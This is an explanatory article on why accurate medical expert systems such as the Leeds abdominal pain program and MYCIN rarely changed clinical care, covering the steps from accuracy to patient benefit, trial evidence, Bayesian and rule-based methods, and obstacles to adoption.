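# Why accurate medical expert systems repeatedly failed to change clinical practice

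## What medical expert systems do, and what must happen before one changes care

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice about a patient by reasoning over stored medical knowledge. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1970s, and many have matched or beaten doctors in published tests of diagnosis or choice of treatment. Most of these were then rarely used in hospitals, or were used but made little difference to patients. Strictly, an expert system works from knowledge that specialists have written down for it, but people also use the name loosely for earlier statistical programs with the same purpose. Decision support is a wider term for any software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a reminder about a particular patient, including pop-ups that warn of a drug allergy.

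### What goes in and what comes out

The input describes one patient by age, symptoms, examination findings, test results and sometimes an image. The output may be a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each, a recommended drug or test, or a comment on what the doctor already plans to do.

Swett, Rothschild and colleagues (*Optimizing Radiologic Workup*, 1989) built DxCON, an experimental program from Yale, to advise doctors on the order of scans for patients whose jaundice probably came from a blocked bile duct. The doctor picked the clinical facts and any earlier scans from menus and entered the next scan they wanted. DxCON then printed a critique in English prose, and the doctor made the decision. In one case, a doctor had ordered an ultrasound for a 74-year-old woman with severe upper abdominal pain who had already had an unremarkable CT scan. According to the critique, ultrasound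 normally comes before CT because it is cheap, portable and sensitive, but her CT had been satisfactory and had left no question open, so there was no reason to do an ultrasound.

Builders have used three broad methods to get from input to output.

- Probabilities. The program stores how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in it, and calculates from these how likely each disease is in a patient with this particular set of findings. The Leeds program for abdominal pain worked this way.
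- Hand-written rules. Specialists' knowledge goes into the program as if-then statements, and the conclusion of one rule can feed the next, as in DxCON and, before it, MYCIN, which advised on infections.
- Patterns learned from data. The program adjusts its own internal numbers until its output fits a set of past examples. Scientific American's *Reality Checkup* describes a network that learned to rule out a heart infection from the test results and vital signs of 189 patients, and today's language models learn in a broadly similar way from very large amounts of text.

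The store of rules, disease descriptions or probabilities from which an expert system reasons is its knowledge base.

### The steps from accuracy to benefit

Even if a program is more accurate than the doctors around it, a patient benefits only if several other things happen. The program has to be right about the patients it is used on, who may differ from the ones in its tests. External validation checks for this by testing the system on patients from places or times that played no part in building it. Someone also has to consult the program, and its advice has to differ from what the clinician would have done without it. The clinician then has to follow the advice when it is right, and the changed decision has to help the patient.

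Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, calls much the same sequence an "information value chain", which runs from a clinician's use of a system through information, decision and care to the patient's outcome. A good result at one link may not produce a good result at the next. Coiera also borrows a strict definition of value from decision theory, under which information that changes neither a decision nor an outcome has zero value, even if it is correct.

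An invented example shows how much of a program's advantage can be lost before it changes care. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor is right about 800 and the program about 900, divided as follows.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 750 | 50 |
| Doctor wrong | 150 | 50 |

The program would correct 150 of the doctor's 200 errors and would go wrong in 50 cases that the doctor had right. If its answer simply replaced the doctor's, 100 more patients would get a correct decision. Now let the doctor consult it in 20% of cases, picked without regard to difficulty, and follow it in half of the disagreements. Of the 200 disagreements, the doctor sees 40. In 30 of these the program is right and in 10 it is wrong. Following half of each kind corrects 15 errors and introduces 5 new ones. The net gain is 10 patients, and the share of correct decisions goes from 80% to 81%:

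gain = share consulted × share followed × (errors corrected − errors introduced) = 0.2 × 0.5 × (150 − 50) = 10

The program has lost nine tenths of its advantage with no change in its accuracy. The formula also gives a rough idea of which improvements help most. If the builders raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, so that the program corrects 175 of the doctor's errors and introduces 25, the gain rises from 10 patients to 15. If they instead leave the program as it is and get doctors to consult it twice as often, the gain rises to 20.

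Assuming that a doctor follows half of the advice at random is crude, and a good doctor should do better. A doctor who could always tell right advice from wrong would get 30 more patients right across the same 40 disagreements. If the doctor consulted the program in every case, the two together would reach 95%, more than either alone. But some doctors have automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice when their own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. They will adopt more of the program's errors.

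The assumption that doctors consult the program on a random fifth of their patients is also doubtful, and the true benefit could be higher or lower than it implies. Doctors who know which cases are hard will use the program where it helps most. But Swett and colleagues pointed out that doctors must realize they need help before they ask for it, so a program like theirs is useless when a doctor is confident but wrong. They proposed connecting the program to the hospital's ordering system, where it could check each request and comment only when something looked wrong.

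In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) pooled 55 controlled studies and found that clinicians used the systems available to them on 34.2% of possible occasions. At that rate, the gain in the example would be 17 patients instead of 10. The studies varied enormously, and most of the systems gave guideline advice in outpatient clinics, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often doctors would consult a diagnostic program. It may also be too high, because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported use, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that studies with higher use were more likely to report it.

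They also looked for features associated with heavier use, and two stood out. Clinicians used a system more when its builders had checked beforehand that the patient data it needed were available and of good quality, and when the project had addressed other obstacles to the behaviour the system was meant to encourage, such as the cost of a drug. Neither feature concerns the quality of the advice. However, the analysis was exploratory and left most of the variation in use unexplained.

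Losses can be just as heavy at later steps. Coiera describes cardiac rehabilitation teams that received computerised reports on the quality of their care. These reports covered groups of patients, so they were not decision support as defined above, but the counts at each step are unusually complete. Of 1,000 indicators, 614 showed poor performance. The teams chose 379 of those for improvement and acted on 31, with no change in patients' outcomes. Coiera concludes that a better tool would have made no difference, because the teams agreed with the reports but could not carry out their own decisions. They might have needed more staff time and firmer leadership to do so.

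In the trials that Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, the effect of decision support almost disappeared at the last step, from changed care to better health. Across 122 trials, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical 39% to about 45%. In the 30 trials that also measured clinical results, such as how many patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 points. However, in a quarter of the trials, care improved by 10 points or more, and Kwan and colleagues could not say what set those trials apart. They excluded specialised diagnostic systems, so their result applies to prompts and alerts inside electronic records and only by analogy to a program that diagnoses disease.

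A technology can succeed without improving outcomes. Coiera's example is a video consultation, which saves the patient a journey and so only has to be no worse than the visit it replaces.

### Sensitivity, specificity and true alarms

A single figure for accuracy, such as the 90% above, combines two kinds of error, missed illnesses and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of well patients whom it doesn't flag. Both are calculated from patients whose condition is already known. A doctor looking at an alarm doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill, and so needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

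When a condition is rare, most of an accurate program's alarms can be false. Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 who are well, so only about 15% of its 116 alarms are true. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients are ill, the same program raises 270 true alarms and 70 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 79% are true. A doctor in the first setting who ignores most alarms is usually right to do so. But the 18 true alarms look just like the false ones, so a doctor with alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that do not matter, may dismiss them too.

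Similar figures are typical of current systems. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of programs that interpret images taken at the bedside or in small clinics, and found a median sensitivity of 93.6% and a median specificity of 90.6%. If 2% of patients were ill, about five in six alarms from a program with both of those values would be false. None of the 20 studies measured what happened to the patients afterwards.

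### Kinds of evaluation

Claims that a system "works" rest on very different kinds of study. The cheapest kind uses written cases. Investigators collect case summaries with a settled diagnosis, run them through the program, and often give the same summaries to doctors for comparison. This tests only the first step, and does so imperfectly, because whoever wrote the summary has already decided which facts mattered.

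A study of clinicians using the system compares the decisions they make with and without it, on paper cases or real patients, so the results also reflect whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice. These results can still be misleading about ordinary practice if the investigators make sure that every participant consults the program.

In a trial that measures patient outcomes, investigators randomly choose which patients or clinics get the system, then count deaths, complications or recoveries. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* describes the equivalent for tests, the test-treatment trial, which randomly assigns patients to different tests and follows their later care. It also notes that improving decisions is only one of the ways a test can affect health, which is a reason to measure health directly.

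The invented program above would produce different results in each study design. On written cases, it scores 90% against the doctor's 80%. In a study where every doctor has to consult it and follows half of the disputed advice, the share of correct decisions rises from 80% to 85%. In ordinary use it rises only to 81%, and the gain in health is smaller still if some of the corrected decisions make no difference to the patient. All three results would be true, but the improvement in ordinary use would be very hard to detect. With conventional statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), detecting a rise from 80% to 81% takes about 25,000 patients in each group.

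Radiologists have had a formal version of this ladder for decades. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, set out six levels: technical quality of the image, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's thinking, effect on treatment, effect on the patient, and costs and benefits to society. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used these levels to sort the published evidence for 173 commercial AI products as of March 2023. About two thirds of the products had peer-reviewed evidence, and 31% had evidence that went beyond accuracy.

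Some outcome trials have had favourable results. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight reported an improvement in some aspect of care, such as earlier recognition of a patient's decline, and two reported fewer deaths. EMJ's *Artificial Intelligence Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* describes a review of randomised trials in cardiology that found gains in efficiency and patients' outcomes. Such trials are still scarce relative to the number of products on sale. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, observe that evaluating a tool properly can cost more than developing it. The news digest Medical Brief quotes Angus on a point raised at the meeting behind that report, that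 the best-evaluated tools have been the least adopted, and vice versa.

### Rival explanations

Builders, critics and doctors have explained the poor record in several ways, and more than one explanation could apply to the same system. Some doubt the accuracy itself, arguing that programs that did well on selected cases would do worse on ordinary patients. The computer scientist Patrick Winston told Scientific American that expert systems had thin knowledge and no common sense, so one might recommend a barrel of penicillin without recognizing that this was absurd. Others point to workflow, meaning the order in which clinicians do their tasks and the people, forms and machines involved. Early programs ran on computers away from the patient's room, and Swett and colleagues warned that doctors might have to type in a lot of information. The programs may also have offered diagnoses when doctors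 were more often unsure about treatment. Another explanation is doctors' attitudes. In the studies that Kouri and colleagues cite, these include low confidence in the technology and a sense of lost autonomy, and the researcher Vimla Patel told Scientific American that doctors do not want to lose control. Edward Shortliffe, then president of the American Medical Informatics Association, blamed unrealistic expectations. There are also legal and regulatory obstacles, because it is unclear who is responsible for harm when a doctor follows a program's wrong advice or rejects its right advice. The last explanation is financial. According to Angus and colleagues, hospitals pay for the licence, training and monitoring, while insurers pay nothing for most uses of AI tools and less than the full cost for the rest.

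## The Leeds program for abdominal pain, 1971 to 1993

The designers of the first diagnostic programs mostly saw diagnosis as a problem of probability. In a 1959 article in *Science*, the computing pioneer Robert Ledley and the radiologist Lee Lusted argued that doctors could calculate how likely each disease was from a patient's findings. In 1961 the cardiologist Homer Warner and colleagues in Salt Lake City applied the idea to congenital heart disease. A decade later the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his team in Leeds, England, applied it to sudden abdominal pain. Theirs was among the first diagnostic programs that hospital doctors used on their own patients. Researchers tested it for about twenty years, so the evidence on why it did not spread is unusually good.

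Abdominal pain suited the method. It was common, and in the first Leeds trial seven categories covered all but 3% of patients. About half had non-specific pain, for which doctors found no serious cause, and more than a quarter had appendicitis. An operation often settled the diagnosis soon afterwards, so the team could check the program's diagnosis against it.

Delaying surgery too long and operating unnecessarily both harm patients. If surgeons wait too long, an inflamed appendix can perforate (burst). According to *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), a review for Britain's National Health Service, the death rate from appendicitis is 0.3% if the appendix is still intact and 1.7% once it has burst. If surgeons operate too readily, they perform more negative laparotomies, in which they open the abdomen and find nothing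 that needs surgery. They can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, but they need to diagnose more accurately to reduce both.

### How the program calculated a diagnosis

Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, describes how the team prepared the data. They first checked whether different doctors recorded each symptom and sign in the same way. They dropped the items on which doctors disagreed and wrote exact definitions for the rest. The doctor recorded these items on a structured form, and at first a research assistant typed them into the computer. The program's probabilities came from the records of real patients. When the team used doctors' estimates instead, the program did significantly worse.

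The calculation uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For each disease, the program starts with the share of patients who have it. It then multiplies by the share of those patients who show each finding on the form:

score for a disease = share of patients with the disease × share of them with finding 1 × share of them with finding 2 × …

Dividing a disease's score by the total of all the scores gives its probability.

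In a simplified example with only two conditions, 36 of every 100 patients have appendicitis and 64 have non-specific pain, roughly the proportions at Leeds. A new patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, the muscles tense when the doctor presses there (a sign called guarding), and the patient has not vomited. The percentages below are invented.

| Finding | Share of appendicitis patients | Share of non-specific pain patients |
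|---|---|---|
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 60% | 15% |
| Guarding | 60% | 20% |
| No vomiting | 30% | 60% |

The score for appendicitis is 36 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 3.89, and the score for non-specific pain is 64 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 1.15. The probability of appendicitis is therefore 3.89 / (3.89 + 1.15), or 77%. The first two findings favour appendicitis by 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, while the absence of vomiting counts against it by 2 to 1.

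Multiplying the shares like this assumes that findings are independent within each disease, so that appendicitis patients with guarding are no more likely than other appendicitis patients to have any other sign. But signs often occur together, as guarding does with rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor's hand lifts away suddenly), because irritation of the abdominal lining causes both. If exactly the same patients had both signs, rebound tenderness would add no information, but the program would still multiply by 3 to 1 a second time, raising the probability of appendicitis from 77% to 91%. Liu and colleagues note that this double counting makes the method's predictions too optimistic.

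Builders accepted the independence assumption because it let them estimate the probabilities from small samples and kept the procedure simple (Séroussi, 1986, *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain when Taking into Account Interactions*). Thirty yes-or-no findings can occur in about a billion combinations, and no hospital could have counted how often each combination occurs. With the assumption, the program needs only thirty percentages for each disease.

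### The trials at Leeds

De Dombal's team first compared the program with surgeons in 1971, using 304 emergency patients admitted to one surgical unit at Leeds. They entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each patient. They did not show the program's diagnosis to the treating doctors, in case it influenced them. The program's most probable disease matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of patients. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%, registrars in 77.0% and the newly qualified house surgeons in 72.2%.

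The patients the program misdiagnosed included eight with conditions outside its list and two whose doctors could not agree on the findings. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, and the senior clinicians identified 75. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 6 patients, and the clinicians did so in 27. Because the clinicians missed more appendicitis and also raised more false alarms, a tendency to operate when in doubt cannot alone explain their errors.

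The comparison favoured the surgeons in one respect, because the senior clinician often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. But the program's builders ran the test themselves, in their own hospital. They compared the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard, and expected it to be of practical value in only a small percentage of cases.

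In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on a trial with 552 patients, in which the program was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%. More surprisingly, the clinicians improved markedly during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and negative laparotomies became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their old levels.

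The relapse makes it unlikely that the surgeons had simply improved with time, but it doesn't show that the program's advice had helped them. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the surgeons might also have gained from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from the discipline of collecting findings in the form the computer needed, neither of which depends on the computer being more accurate than the doctor.

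### The eight-hospital study

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop machines such as the Commodore PET and the Apple IIe, and compared each new patient with about 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a test of the program in eight English hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The hospitals saw 4,075 of the patients during a baseline period before they had the program and 12,662 during the test period. De Dombal was one of the investigators.

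| | Baseline | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Negative laparotomies fell from 313 to 174 a year, so the surgeons had reduced both kinds of error. In three hospitals that put the computer in the emergency department, the share of patients admitted fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy rose partly because doctors gave a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the first doctor gave none in 14% of baseline cases but only 2% of test cases. However, firm but wrong diagnoses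 also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%.

To separate the effects of the system's parts, the investigators divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups that received the structured forms alone, the forms with a computer, the forms with feedback on their own performance, or all three. With forms alone, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and a computer it reached 64.8%, and with all three every hospital averaged at least 68%. On these figures, the paper form accounted for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained with the form and computer together.

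Adams and colleagues encouraged doctors to get the computer's advice on 7,757 patients. The doctors ran the program themselves for only 44.5% of these patients, and a research assistant ran it for another 29.6%. Time was a bigger problem than distrust for the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards. Of these, 30% complained that the system took too much time when they were busy, while only four disapproved of it on principle. More than nine in ten thought it should be more widely available.

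The main weakness of the study is its before-and-after design. If results improve after a hospital installs a computer, the cause may be another change in the same months, such as the arrival of a better surgeon. Doctors may also take more care because they know researchers are checking their work. Adams and colleagues thought it unreasonable to assign patients to the system at random, because the system was meant to educate doctors, who would apply what they learned to later patients. Instead, they checked that the numbers and types of patients had stayed much the same, and they staggered the system's introduction in four hospitals. Staggering makes a coincidence of timing less likely, but the doctors still knew they were in a study. Liu and colleagues add that the hospitals followed different protocols, and that the investigators should not have pooled them as one study. However, the trends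 were similar across hospitals, which is harder to explain by local events.

### Accuracy away from the Leeds wards

In the eight-hospital study, the program itself was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors or assistants ran through it, far below its 91.8% at Leeds. The 68.2% excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious to the doctor, but including them raised the program's accuracy only to a little over 70%.

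The program had already lost accuracy within the same Leeds hospital. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, tried it on 1,196 emergency patients there. It was right in 65% of cases, and the doctors, using a structured case sheet, in 65.6%. The program's data came from surgical patients, while the emergency department saw a much wider mix of conditions. Kirkeby and Risø had a similar result in a small study in rural Norway, where 18% of patients had conditions that a slightly modified Leeds program could not classify, and it was right in 53% of cases against the doctors' 65%.

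The most damaging test came from Scotland. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) compared two versions of the program with clinicians in 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The original version was right in 48% to 59% of cases, the amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems using Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

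That verdict is probably too sweeping. The original version had no categories for gynaecological or urinary disease, and the doctors made poor use of the forms and the computer. The formula can also do better on Scottish patients. CLRC, a machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London, analysed 6,387 patients with abdominal pain in a project with an Edinburgh hospital. A simple Bayesian method chose correctly among nine diseases in 74% of cases, almost as often as consultants (76%) and more often than registrars (65%) or junior doctors (61%). Two alternative methods were correct in 64% and 65% of cases. Double counting does not seem to have done much harm there, perhaps because it can exaggerate the probability of the top-ranked disease without changing which disease ranks first.

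Hasman gives two reasons why the program did worse in new places. One is that hospitals receive different patients, depending on whom family doctors refer. At Whipps Cross Hospital in London, which took part in the eight-hospital study, about 67% of patients with abdominal pain had non-specific pain and about 6% had appendicitis. With those proportions, the invented patient above has a 35% chance of appendicitis. A program that still used the proportions from the surgical ward would report a 77% chance.

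The other reason is that doctors in different hospitals used the same words differently. If doctors at one hospital write "guarding" for slight tension that doctors at another would ignore, the stored percentages no longer apply. Hasman warns that the program could then become dangerous, and says doctors at a new site needed training to get the best results from it. Decades later, a commercial program for predicting sepsis lost accuracy at a new hospital in much the same way.

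Such losses were common among programs and scoring systems for abdominal pain. Liu and colleagues pooled 32 studies and compared tests of a tool at the hospital that developed it with tests elsewhere. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a patient with the disease divided by the odds in a patient without it. This ratio was about eight times as high at the hospital that developed the tool, with a plausible range from three to fifteen. For example, if a tool's sensitivity and specificity were both 90% where it was developed, an eightfold drop in the ratio would lower both to about 76%. The ratio was also about three times as high when developers evaluated their own tool. These associations come from very different studies, but both are reasons to discount the first Leeds results.

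### Why hospitals stopped using it

In 1987 seven health districts in the North Western Region of England began a trial of the system. After 12 months only two were still using it for routine patient care. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed people involved in the trial, including each district's chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system and clerical staff. They identified three main obstacles: consultants had not supported the system, junior doctors had a negative attitude to it, and there was too little clerical help.

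None of the three is a complaint about accuracy, though low accuracy could have contributed to the doctors' attitudes. The shortage of clerical help may have mattered more than it sounds, because assistants had run two fifths of the cases that went through the computer in the eight-hospital study. A part-time assistant cost about £3,000 a year, more than the £2,500 price of the equipment. A hospital that bought the equipment without paying for an assistant had a different system from the one in the published study.

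Doctors also lost enthusiasm for the Leeds system. In a study by Clifford and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, they used it for 64% of eligible patients at first and later for only 10%. Hasman blames the time it took. Getting a prediction from the desktop version took about five minutes, too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day, especially as the program dealt with only one problem. De Dombal's group could not easily widen its scope, because attempts to add gynaecological disorders and indigestion had failed.

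Evidence from another abdominal pain program also suggests that time mattered. Liu and colleagues report that emergency doctors used it for 15% of patients in 1982, when each consultation took six minutes over a telephone link to a mainframe. In 1991 a version on a personal computer took two minutes, and doctors used it for 44% of patients. However, the 1991 doctors were a different group and may have been more comfortable with computers.

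Swett and colleagues raised the problem that doctors who are confident but wrong do not ask for advice, which a faster program would not have solved. Hasman describes an experiment with a different system, which advised emergency doctors on treating fractures. Before consulting it, the doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Hasman concludes that hospitals would use such programs widely only if the programs were part of the system in which staff already recorded patients' data.

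### The forms, the feedback and the computer

Few people disputed that care had improved in the hospitals that took part in the studies. In the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) criticized the published trials for poor design, bias and selective reporting, and called the computer less accurate than clinicians. But Sutton accepted that care and outcomes had improved when the system was introduced. He attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some of it to feedback, and advised researchers to work on those instead of the computer.

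In 1992 the surgeon J. Wellwood, an investigator in the eight-hospital study, and colleagues published an analysis from Whipps Cross that compared the parts directly. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues' reanalysis, and sensitivity refers to the first doctor's diagnosis.

| Doctors' support | Patients | Sensitivity for appendicitis | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
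| Forms | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Forms, computer and monthly feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Admissions fell when doctors had the forms and fell again when they had feedback, but the computer had no effect on admissions. It may have helped doctors to recognise appendicitis, but only 73 patients in the forms-and-computer group had the disease, so the difference between 42% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Differences in perforations and negative laparotomies could also be due to chance. Wellwood and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from forms on which the doctor had to write down a diagnosis.

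Liu and colleagues treat all four rows as a randomised comparison, which is doubtful for the first. In that row, doctors admitted 689 of 1,610 patients. Adams and colleagues had reported almost the same figures, 689 of 1,611, for Whipps Cross before the system arrived. The unsupported doctors were therefore probably an earlier group, and the apparent benefit of the forms has the same weakness as any other before-and-after result. The comparisons among the three supported groups, which are the ones relevant to the computer's effect, are more trustworthy.

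Doctors with access to the computer used it in 50% of eligible cases, and its output was available before they made their diagnosis in only 39%, so in most cases the program could not have influenced that diagnosis, however accurate it was. The result is a fair estimate of what the computer added in a busy emergency department, but it probably understates what prompt advice could have done.

Researchers at Leeds and its partner hospitals defended the program against its critics. Adams and colleagues had already written in 1986 that the computer was "merely a part" of a package that motivated inexperienced doctors to work correctly, and that the improvement was beyond dispute whatever the computer's share of it. In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, de Dombal (1990) defended the approach by citing studies of nearly 100,000 patients. In *Can computer aided teaching packages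 improve clinical care*, de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) reported data on 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and at Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire. Doctors who had forms and live computer advice did better than those who had only forms, and doctors who had forms and a computer teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice.

The finding about teaching supports the package more than the diagnostic program. If doctors can learn the same lessons beforehand, they don't need to consult a computer while a patient is waiting, which largely removes the complaint about time. But the hospital then has a training course instead of a machine that advises on each patient. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program, although the result depends heavily on their assumptions.

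There is also some evidence that the computer contributed. In hospitals that had used the system for years, perforations and negative laparotomies rose back towards their old rates when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors kept filling in the forms. Without a randomised comparison, it is hard to tell whether the rise came from losing the program's advice or the attention that came with it. Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2003 and found only one randomised trial of an abdominal pain tool's effect on care, the one at Whipps Cross.

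## MYCIN and rule-based advice on infections, 1972 to 1984

In the spring of 1972, while Tim de Dombal's team was testing its program in Leeds, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University in California began work on a different kind of program, MYCIN. Edward Shortliffe described the first version in his 1974 doctoral dissertation. MYCIN advised on bacteremia, in which bacteria enter the blood, and later also on meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain.

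A laboratory can take a day or two to identify the microbe causing a severe infection, and the patient may not survive the wait. The doctor therefore has to decide which microbes are likely, or too dangerous to leave untreated, and choose drugs that work against all of them without giving more than necessary. The Stanford group had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose badly.

### The objection to statistical programs

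MYCIN's builders could have used Bayes's theorem, as the Leeds team did, but their main objection was that doctors could not see why a statistical program had reached its conclusion. A surgeon who asked why the Leeds program favoured appendicitis would have got only a string of percentages. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Shortliffe and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the builders recall being convinced that doctors had rejected such programs largely for this reason. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, likewise argued that people would accept a program more readily if it could explain itself.

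The builders admitted that they were relying on intuition, since they could not test their idea without putting a program into a clinic. Experience with the Leeds program gives their idea little support, because users objected more to the time the program took than to using it in principle.

Choosing a drug by calculation was also impractical. The builders would have needed the probability of each finding with each organism and a value for each possible outcome of treatment. Stanford's specialists could not or would not supply so many numbers, but they could state rules of thumb.

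### Rules and backward chaining

A MYCIN rule links a few conditions to a conclusion and carries a number for how strongly they support it. These three are simplified and invented:

- Rule A: if the meningitis is bacterial and the patient has a purple rash, the organism is meningococcus (0.6).
- Rule B: if the meningitis is bacterial and the patient lives in crowded quarters, the organism is meningococcus (0.5).
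- Rule C: if the spinal fluid contains many white blood cells of the kind that attacks bacteria, the meningitis is bacterial (1.0).

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from the conclusion back to the data. In this example, it starts with the goal of identifying the organism and looks up every rule that bears on it, A and B. Rule A's first condition, that the meningitis is bacterial, becomes a new goal, so the program looks up rule C, which depends on the white cell count. No rule can work out that count, so the program asks the doctor. If the answer satisfies rule C, the program returns to rule A and asks about the rash. It then tries rule B even if rule A has succeeded, because each rule adds evidence.

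With this method the program asked only for facts that some rule needed. It also controlled the conversation, so the doctor could answer in a word or two and the program never had to interpret a free-form description of the patient. But a doctor who knew the crucial fact could not enter it until the program asked for it.

The finished knowledge base held about 450 rules, about 1,000 further facts in tables and the names of 120 organisms. Because the rules were separate from the procedure that applied them, the builders could add a rule without rewriting the program. They could also remove the medical knowledge and reuse the procedure, which they named EMYCIN, for unrelated subjects such as tax advice. But the program could draw only on what its rules and tables contained. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, as the source of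 a male patient's sample, and MYCIN accepted the entry.

### Certainty factors

The number on each rule is its certainty factor. In terms of probability, it is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

certainty factor = (probability with the evidence − probability without it) / (1 − probability without it)

If a finding raises the probability of an organism from 20% to 60%, it removes 40 of the 80 percentage points of doubt, so the factor is 0.5. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second removes its share of whatever doubt the first has left:

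combined certainty = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

If a patient has the purple rash and also lives in crowded quarters, the certainty of meningococcus is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, whichever rule is applied first. A rule contributes less when one of its conditions is itself uncertain. If the certainty that the meningitis is bacterial were only 0.8, rule A would contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The builders also set a cut-off of 0.2, below which the program did not pursue a conclusion. This was mainly to spare the doctor pointless questions, but it could also exclude a conclusion that more than one rule supported. Two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.19, so without other evidence the program would leave streptococcus off its list.

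MYCIN's builders conceded in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, that certainty factors had no firm basis in probability theory. The specialists' numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. Enough weak clues could also make almost any conclusion look certain, since ten rules at 0.3 combine to 0.97. MYCIN could count overlapping findings twice, as the Leeds program did, unless the rule writers allowed for the overlap.

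These faults seem to have done little harm to the advice. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, two members of the group made the certainty factors much coarser and found that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed. A rough scale was good enough because the program only had to separate the organisms worth treating from the rest, not rank them precisely.

### Answers to WHY and HOW

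Whenever the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. In the example, typing WHY after the question about white cells would display rule C. Typing it again would display rule A, which depends on whether the meningitis is bacterial. The doctor could also type HOW to see which rule had led to a conclusion. Asking how the program had concluded that the meningitis was bacterial would again display rule C.

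To explain its advice, MYCIN only had to keep a list of the rules it had used, but it could not explain the rules themselves. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules were a compressed form of a deeper understanding of disease, and that only this understanding could justify them. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. MYCIN could cite the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

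### The bacteremia evaluations

In the first formal test, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia and approved just under 75% of it. MYCIN's builders then refined the rules considerably and repeated the test in the mid-1970s with another 15 cases and ten specialists, five of them from other centres. Approval was again about 75%.

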